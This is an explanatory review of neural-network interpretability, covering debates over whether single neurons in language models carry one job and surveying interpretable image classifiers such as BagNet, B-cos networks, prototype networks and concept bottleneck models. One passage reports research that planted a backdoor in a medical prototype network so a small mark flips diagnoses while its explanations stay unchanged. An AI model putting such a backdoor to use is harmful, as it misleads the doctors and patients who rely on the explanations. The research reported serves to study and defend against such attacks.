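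He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In the small versions one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons respond to particular kinds. Under the superposition account, we would expect unrelated things to share neurons in the small versions.

In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut an early layer, which the signal could not bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still readable, but each covered more. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears, because the toy model predicts sharing only for features that are usually absent, and almost every photograph contains curves. Shrinking a late layer, where features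 such as "violin" are rare, would be a fairer test.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes an explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, for neurons that respond to a strange assortment of things. In his account, a neuron starts by responding to one thing and during training extends to something closely related, then to something closely related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

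Under recursive generalization, a path connects a neuron's first role to its second, and a researcher can look for it, whereas under superposition, knowing the second role doesn't help the researcher work out the first.

The danger is that people can find a path between almost any two things. 高 passes on an example that leads from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in a field of flowers and finally green broccoli. If this many steps are allowed, no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture. The idea that neurons grow through such steps is testable only if the steps appear during training in the order the explanation requires. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow in this way. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They were expanding to cover sensibly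 related things.

### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Researchers considered neurons in language models even harder to interpret than neurons in image classifiers. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. That year OpenAI researchers found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

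Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gives very different figures. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and the audit examines each sign separately, calling it a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

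According to a long footnote, these numbers are only approximate, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, how deep in the network the neuron sits, and what counts as "one thing". One neuron activates strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting these weak responses gives more functions per neuron. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

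The 90 per cent is one person's estimate under a flexible rule. It can't be compared directly with the 2023 figures because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. A fair comparison would use either the old scale or the new audit on both models.

### What single neurons can carry

Other researchers have tested neurons without relying on anyone's sense of what belongs together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many neurons Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

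They measured the model's preference as the gap between its scores for the right and wrong verb forms. They then ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the gap, kept the top k, and fixed all the others at their average values. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

(gap with the circuit only − gap with every neuron fixed) / (gap in the full model − gap with every neuron fixed)

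If the gaps are 3.8 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 with everything fixed, faithfulness is 0.95. Another test did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, which should destroy the preference.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to score nearly perfectly on both tests. This circuit was as small as the best ones that Arora and colleagues could build from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier work had found neurons much worse than these features because it measured each neuron layer's output after the layer's weights had mixed the neurons together, and because it used a noisier method to estimate contributions. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate closed the remaining gap.

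The result is solid but narrow. The test covers only the choice between two forms of one verb. The model's attention layers, which carry information between words, still run during the test, and the 200 neurons do not account for them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what activates it. One neuron in an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is John the Ripper), although its inputs seem as strange a mixture as cats and cars. An automatic description of those inputs did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about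 1 per cent of the time or less.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, appeared in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, so most of the network is idle at any moment. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0 nats, it would have risen by 0.058 nats, and the model would typically have given the right token about 6 per cent less probability.

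Sparsity makes labelling easier, because a label has to cover only the strong activations that the model depends on. Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping the cases that worked alike. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado that occasionally serves for "tornado". They accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

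They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text is rarely related to what the neuron responds to. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description and replace the real values with the predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, so a description captures most of what a typical neuron does when it is strongly active.

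### Twenty-three models

Tigges and colleagues took all their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) tests whether those figures hold across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allows the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and finds how many neurons each model must keep per token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

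| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of this rise may come from how it was measured. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9 per cent of the loss is smaller in nats. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. There is far more to read in a large model to cover everything that matters to one prediction, even though a larger share of the model is irrelevant to that prediction.

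Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8 per cent of active neurons also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces that share to 12 per cent.

Routing may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. No one has run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

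### Labelled neurons and understood networks

Critics of the essay mostly grant that many neurons have sensible labels, but deny that this amounts to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also attributes to Nanda the complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

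Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have one main job, while Hilton's figure is about how the model works, which also depends on how the neurons combine. Someone who knew the main job of every neuron might still not know how they work together.

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, the model would still fail Lipton's test of simulatability. A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than three days to read the labels, and would then have to work out how the activations add up, reinforce one another or cancel.

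Small circuits avoid the problem of quantity but raise a different one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) starts with a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 0.91, so by the usual standard the "Lion King" group explains the answer.

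The paper then examines whether 17 neurons would have been enough, or four completely different ones. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so the experimenters tested every one for similar two-step questions in three smaller models. In most cases, giving the 12 neurons the activations they have in response to the first step of the question changed the final answer, and random neurons never did this. But a few of the 12 were usually enough, and in many cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Someone who had found only one of those subsets would have had a labelled explanation and no sign that it was incomplete.

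Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stand for related concepts. They conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. The spread is likely to matter more than the readability to someone who wants to correct a fact, since editing one well-labelled neuron may leave the old answer in place.

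According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The critics stress this last point, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how much labels help. Labels help a good deal if they let researchers study a network directly, without first training another network to untangle it. The results of Arora and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues support this for particular behaviours and strong activations.

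To support the larger claim, researchers would have to replace the activations of many neurons at once with activations predicted from their descriptions, including weak activations, and show that the model still worked. Repairing 73 per cent of the damage from one missing neuron is well short of that, because errors could add up across thousands of simultaneous predictions.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

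## Image classifiers that show which pixels or examples produced the score

A designer can build a network with a readable step instead of trying to explain a finished one. Image classifiers of this kind usually keep the learned features but simplify how the network turns them into a score. A BagNet shows how much each small patch of a photograph added to the score, a B-cos network shows how much each pixel added, and a prototype network shows which pieces of training images the new image resembles. The rest of each network is as hard to read as before, so its accuracy is of little use without a statement of what the design lets people read.

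### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, started from ResNet-50, an ordinary network with 50 layers. They replaced many of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, so that each unit at the top depends only on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a weighted sum turns those into an evidence score for each class. The program then averages over all the patches:

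score for class c = average over patches p of (evidence for c in p)

The patch scores therefore account for the whole total. Suppose a photograph has four patches. Their scores for "tench", a large fish, are 6, 2, 0 and 0, and their scores for "goldfish" are 1 each. Tench wins with an average of 2, against 1 for goldfish. If the first patch scored 0 for tench, the tench average would fall to 0.5 and goldfish would win, so the scores show that the answer depends on that patch.

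| Classifier | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed local features | up to 75% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary network that uses the whole image | 90.1% |

A 33-pixel patch covers about 2 per cent of the standard 224-by-224 image, and a 17-pixel patch about 0.6 per cent. Surprisingly, such small patches, even unordered, are enough to come within 2.5 points of VGG-16. The restriction lowers accuracy much more when the classes look alike. In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on photographs of 120 dog breeds, where a 17-pixel BagNet got 62.3 per cent right and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 87.2 per cent. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

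The maps showed that the BagNets identified tench, a fish that anglers usually hold up in photographs, largely by fingers against a greenish background. The BagNets recognised book jackets by their lettering, so they confused them with T-shirts and websites.

Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks work in a partly similar way. When they scrambled images in a way that kept local textures but lost the overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found the scrambled images much harder. They also found that the patches that matter to a BagNet matter to ResNet-50. When they masked the 100 small squares that a 33-pixel BagNet ranked as most important, about an eighth of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class dropped to 0.29. It dropped only to 0.38 when they masked the squares chosen by the best of four post hoc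 methods, all of which had full access to ResNet-50.

BagNets most closely resemble VGG-16. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interact more, and a BagNet cannot represent these interactions. For example, it would give a picture of five loose wheels a higher "bicycle" score than a photograph of a bicycle.

A patch score also doesn't show what the network detected in the patch, because a deep network still turns the pixels into evidence. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge this by using "interpretability" only for the way the evidence is combined. They learned about the fingers by collecting the highest-scoring tench patches and looking for what they had in common. The same kind of guesswork produced the "cats and cars" label for a neuron in InceptionV1, but it is safer here because nothing outside the patch can have affected the score.

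### Exact contributions from every pixel

B-cos networks give up the small patches and change the arithmetic of each unit instead. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products, which equals

|w| × |x| × cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers and θ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fixed the length of w at 1 and raised the cosine to a power B, usually 2, while keeping its sign:

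B-cos(x; w) = |x| × |cos θ|ᴮ × sign(cos θ)

If the weights are (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), the input's length is 5 and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.6. An ordinary unit outputs 3, and a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. For an input of this length, the B-cos unit can output 5 only if the input points in the same direction as the weights.

The same formula can be written as |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ × (w · x). For any one input the first factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies the input by a fixed list of weights, here 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). A whole layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and a chain of matrices multiplies out to a single one:

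f(x) = W_L(x) × … × W₂(x) × W₁(x) × x = W(x) × x

If a second unit with weights (0, 1) receives the same input, its cosine is 0.8, its weights for this input are (0, 0.8), and its output is 3.2. A final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) then receives (1.8, 3.2). Its cosine is 0.991, so its weights become (0.595, 0.793). Multiplying through the two layers gives overall weights of 0.357 and 0.634 on the original inputs. The first input contributes 0.357 × 3, or 1.07, and the second contributes 0.634 × 4, or 2.54, which add up to the network's output of 3.61. The same calculation on a photograph gives every pixel's exact share of the score. Most B-cos networks have no added constants, because a constant would contribute to the score without coming from any pixel.

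As *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, ordinary networks can be rewritten in almost the same way, but the resulting weights generally don't correspond to anything recognisable. The weights of a B-cos network become recognisable through training. The network can give a class its highest possible score only if the units in every layer line up with their inputs, so training for high scores on the right class pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The weights for a class look like the object when plotted as an image.

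Böhle and colleagues converted four standard networks and trained them on ImageNet. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the method to newer designs, including vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another.

| Network | Version | Ordinary, top-1 | B-cos, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2022 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 2022 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
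| DenseNet-121 | 2022 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| InceptionNet | 2022 | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 2023 | 80.9% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 2023 | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 2023 | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Largest transformer with added convolutional layers | 2023 | 77.9% | 77.8% |

B-cos versions of the older networks lose two points of accuracy or less. The loss reaches ten points for the smallest transformer and is close to zero for the largest ones. The 2023 paper attributes the loss on ConvNeXt to a training procedure that other researchers had tuned for ordinary ConvNeXt networks, which is plausible but untested. The best B-cos network in these experiments scored 80.2 per cent, about four points below the best ordinary network, a ConvNeXt-Base that scored 84.1. B-cos networks also took up to 60 per cent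 longer to train and run in the 2022 version.

Changing the exponent B gives an unusually direct measurement of the tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent but made the pixel maps better at locating the right object. The standard test of this puts nine photographs in a grid and measures what share of the positive contribution to a class falls on the right photograph. An even spread would score 11 per cent. The 2023 B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90 per cent on ImageNet photographs, compared with about 27 per cent for a popular post hoc method applied to the ordinary ResNet-50.

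Users can convert an ordinary trained network into a B-cos network instead of training one from scratch. *B-cosification* (2024) shows that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and added constants. To convert it, users remove the constants, raise B to 2 and train the network a little further. According to *B-cos LM* (2025), which adapts the idea to language models, converted networks give explanations as faithful as those from networks trained from scratch, with much less training.

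### What a pixel map leaves out

An exact map shows which pixels produced the score but not what the network responded to in them. If a bird's beak contributes most, the network could be responding to its colour, its shape or the edge between beak and sky, and each would lead to different mistakes on new photographs.

The map is also exact only for the input it was computed from. In the single unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the second number contributes nothing and the first contributes all 1.8. Yet if the second number changed from 4 to 0, the output would rise from 1.8 to 3, because the input would then line up with the weights. A pixel with a contribution of zero can therefore still strongly affect the output. Wolf and colleagues prove that B-cos maps satisfy six formal requirements for faithful explanations, one of which is that a feature must get some credit if changing it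 alone changes the prediction. But their proof holds the weights W(x) fixed while the input changes, and in this example the weights do change. The contributions correctly divide up the score for a given picture, but they are less reliable for predicting the score if the picture were different.

Böhle and colleagues answer the question of "what" by drawing the same maps for units in the middle of the network. In layer 87 of a DenseNet-121, they found units that responded to wheels, faces and eyes, and they checked the first 100 images for each unit they displayed. Several other units responded to watermarks, which can help identify a class if only some classes' photographs carry them. These maps help with finding faults, but people still have to name each unit from examples, and a score depends on many units at once.

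Exact maps also revealed a problem with the training. Some of the 2023 networks took positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. This made their maps hard to understand, even though they were accurate. The researchers changed the training targets so that wrong classes no longer needed strongly negative scores, and the maps then concentrated on the object.

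### Comparing birds with stored examples

For images, Rudin proposes ProtoPNet, a neural network with a readable final stage. She built it with Chen, Li and colleagues (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). It justifies an answer with examples, much as a birdwatcher might say that a bird has the head of one species and the wing bars of another.

An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same length, with ten for each class. It measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and the list at each position, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

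similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Each class's total is a weighted sum of the similarities. Each prototype starts with weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on identifying a species by ruling out others.

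Chen and colleagues give the similarities for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. The score is 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. If these were the only two classes, with one prototype each and the starting weights, the totals would be

clay-coloured: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

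Brewer's: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

and the network would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of about 98 per cent. With the negative weights at zero, the probability would be about 92 per cent.

A prototype starts as a list of numbers that people can't view as an image. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the numbers for the most similar patch in a training image of the same class, and users see that patch. Chen and colleagues tested the design on 200 bird species, using photographs cropped to the bird.

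| Underlying network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network for the two weakest networks and up to 3.5 points less accurate for the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but an explanation then involves three times as many prototypes. The result also depends on the data and the training procedure. On Wolf and colleagues' dog breeds, a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-50 got 49.2 per cent with its original training procedure and 74.7 per cent with a later one. The higher score was still more than 12 points below the ordinary network's.

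### Bird species recognised from car parts

A ProtoPNet explanation depends entirely on distances between lists of numbers, and an opaque network computes those lists. Brendel and Bethge pointed out in a 2019 footnote that two images can have similar lists without sharing anything a person would recognise. ProtoPNet also draws a box on the photograph by stretching its 7-by-7 grid over it, but each position in a deep network can depend on pixels far outside its own square, so the box may not show which pixels produced the match. BagNet avoids this problem by limiting which pixels each position can depend on.

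Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested the objection in *Birds look like cars*. They took ProtoViT, a 2024 successor to ProtoPNet that uses a vision transformer, and replaced its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars. After further training, the most accurate version still identified 85.7 per cent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent before. In a slightly less accurate version, the strongest reason for calling one bird a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. That version also matched black wings to black car doors. The swap reduced accuracy most in the smallest of the three networks, by nearly seven percentage points.

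Baniecki and Biecek's experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes mean what they appear to mean. Accuracy was 85.6 per cent with prototypes from bird species outside the data set. Few users would notice anything wrong with these prototypes, though they would notice car doors at once. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable, but the experiment supports a weaker claim because they altered the model. Bird prototypes might still be meaningful in an unaltered one.

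Their other attack matters more for safety. They planted a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network that other researchers had applied to medical images, so that a small mark in a corner of the picture would flip the diagnosis. It worked about 85 per cent of the time on average. In the most successful case, a skin-lesion network's normal accuracy fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent, and the mark changed 91 per cent of its answers. The explanation could stay almost the same when the mark was added, so a doctor who checked the highlighted areas would have no warning. The attacker needs access to training, so the risk is mainly to people who use models they did not train.

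Some successors had already addressed parts of the problem. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool share prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, so there are fewer to inspect. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains each prototype separately after training, which brings back the post hoc methods that prototypes were supposed to replace. According to *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022), XProtoNet allows a prototype to cover an area of any size. PIP-Net was itself designed to stop patches that look different to people from counting as similar, and its training rewards the network for giving two altered copies of an image the same prototypes. The backdoor applies to PIP-Net, but the car substitution does not, because PIP-Net does not copy prototypes from training images.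 Networks that base their decisions on labelled concepts are harder to fool in either way, because the labels restrict what each concept can mean.

*ProtoQuant* (2026) applies prototypes to general photographs as well as to images of closely related species. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends a type of formal explanation for prototype-based classifiers from one measure of similarity to several. A formal explanation can establish which similarities led to the answer, but the features the network uses to measure those similarities remain opaque.

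### Examples with pixel maps

Wolf and colleagues' SIC replaces ProtoPNet's ordinary convolutional layers with B-cos layers, so each similarity has an exact map of pixel contributions. It also compares whole images instead of parts. The program sorts each class's training images into three clusters and takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster as a support image. A class's score is the sum of the new image's similarities to that class's three support images, divided by a scaling constant, plus another constant. A user sees the three support images, how much each one counted, and which pixels in each support image and the new image were responsible.

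| Design | Dog breeds | Everyday objects | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| B-cos | 85.5% | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| SIC | 83.5% | 97.0% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPNet, best result | 74.7% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 62.3% | 94.6% | 77.7% |

(The first four designs use ResNet-50 for dogs and objects, except that ProtoPNet's figure for objects comes from DenseNet-121. With ResNet-50 it got 89.3 per cent. All four use DenseNet-121 for X-rays.)

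SIC's accuracy is within one percentage point of the ordinary network's on objects and X-rays, but it makes nearly 30 per cent more errors on dog breeds. The comparison with ProtoPNet is somewhat unfair, because Wolf and colleagues searched for good training settings for most of the other designs but used published settings for ProtoPNet. On cropped photographs of the 200 bird species, SIC was 79.8 per cent accurate, which is within the range originally reported for ProtoPNet.

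Wolf and colleagues also tested the explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed one at a time. One test checks whether removing the parts that an explanation ranks as important lowers the class score accordingly. ProtoPNet scored 0.24 out of 1, B-cos 0.69, SIC 0.72 and BagNet 0.76. On this measure, BagNet's simple sum of patches is still the most trustworthy, and ProtoPNet's explanations are poor even without an attack.

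SIC's maps can expose mistakes, but someone has to interpret them. In one support image for "person", much of the evidence came from two ceiling lights. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to detect a pair of eyes. That is a reasonable guess, but the map cannot confirm it. *COMIX* (2025) also combines B-cos layers with prototypes.

### Putting the readable step last

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that in a B-cos network the simple sum over pixels appears only after someone multiplies all the layers together. Their own design, the PiNet, makes that sum the last thing the network computes:

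score = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

The zᵢ are features that people can understand, which in the experiments are the pixels. The πᵢ(x) are coefficients, one per pixel, that a neural network computes from the whole image. One part of the network compresses the image into internal features, and another, the decoder, expands those features into the map of coefficients.

PiNets were tested on simple drawings of squares, circles and triangles. The network had to report whether a drawing contained a triangle, and its coefficients were supposed to pick out the triangles. A version with a crude decoder was highly accurate, but its maps were close to chance at locating the triangles. Its early layers had already determined the answer, and the network then spread coefficients over the image in an arbitrary pattern that added up to the right total. The maps correctly showed how the model computed its score but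 were useless as explanations. A decoder that preserves the spatial layout fixed this, and training the network with the correct maps for 25 drawings, 3 per cent of the training set, improved the maps further without reducing accuracy. PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks.

The second test was to map floods from satellite images. It compared a PiNet that learned only from the total flooded area in each image with SegNet, a standard network that learned from a label on every pixel. The PiNet's average error in flooded area was 57 per cent lower, as expected of a model trained on areas. Its water maps were less accurate, overlapping with the true ones by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for SegNet.

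Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that the design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. This matters little in flood mapping, where the task is only to locate the water, but more in telling dog breeds apart, where a user also needs to know what the network found at each location. PiNets have no published ImageNet results to compare with those of BagNet and B-cos.

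## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

A pixel map or a matching photograph leaves the user to work out what the network responded to. The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses a list of named concepts in advance. One part of the model, g, turns the image into a score for each concept, such as "black wing", and another part, f, works out the class from those scores alone:

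concept scores = g(image)

class = f(concept scores)

Researchers built models like this for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one unit per concept, then trained each unit to match its concept. The layers below, which make up g, are as hard to interpret as before. In their bird classifier, f is just one weighted sum per species.

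### Two losses and three ways to train

Each training image needs a class label and a label for every concept. The label loss measures how bad the class prediction is, and the concept loss does the same for the concept scores.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts, so f never encounters g's mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's actual scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

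label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

When λ is 0, training is ordinary and the concept units can represent anything. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

### Correcting a cowbird's eye

The shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird are both dark birds, but the bronzed cowbird has red eyes. Suppose a photograph shows a bronzed cowbird with its eye in shadow, and g gives 0.9 for "black wing" and only 0.2 for "red eye". With invented weights, the species scores are:

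| Species | Weight on "black wing" | Weight on "red eye" | Constant | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny cowbird | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Cardinal | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The model classifies the bird as a shiny cowbird with a probability of 75 per cent. A user who can see that the eye is red changes the value for red eye from 0.2 to 1, and f recalculates the scores. The classification changes to bronzed cowbird, with a probability of 88 per cent. The user needs to recognise a red eye but doesn't need to know anything about cowbirds. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction a test-time intervention.

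### Results on birds and knees

The bird data set, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, which Koh and colleagues classified using 112 yes-or-no concepts. Their other task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The error on the knee task is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades.

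| Model | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row is the fairest comparison because it also learned from the concept labels. The joint bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than that network's on birds, and it did about equally well on knees. The knee result is less surprising because radiologists assess the grade from these same concepts. Using concepts also reduced the amount of training data needed, as a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the ordinary network trained on all of them.

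Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. Independent bottlenecks benefited most, because their f was trained on true concepts. When λ was too small, corrections made a joint knee model slightly worse. No radiologist took part in these tests, and for birds the researchers assumed that users never misjudge a concept.

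They also tested for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottlenecks 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share each concept, so the background is a weaker clue to a concept than to a species.

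### Costly labels and incomplete lists

Labelling 312 attributes in every CUB photograph took about 3.7 million judgements, and each photograph had only one annotator, who was not a bird expert. Some annotators called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows were labelled "black wing", every crow photograph got that label. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

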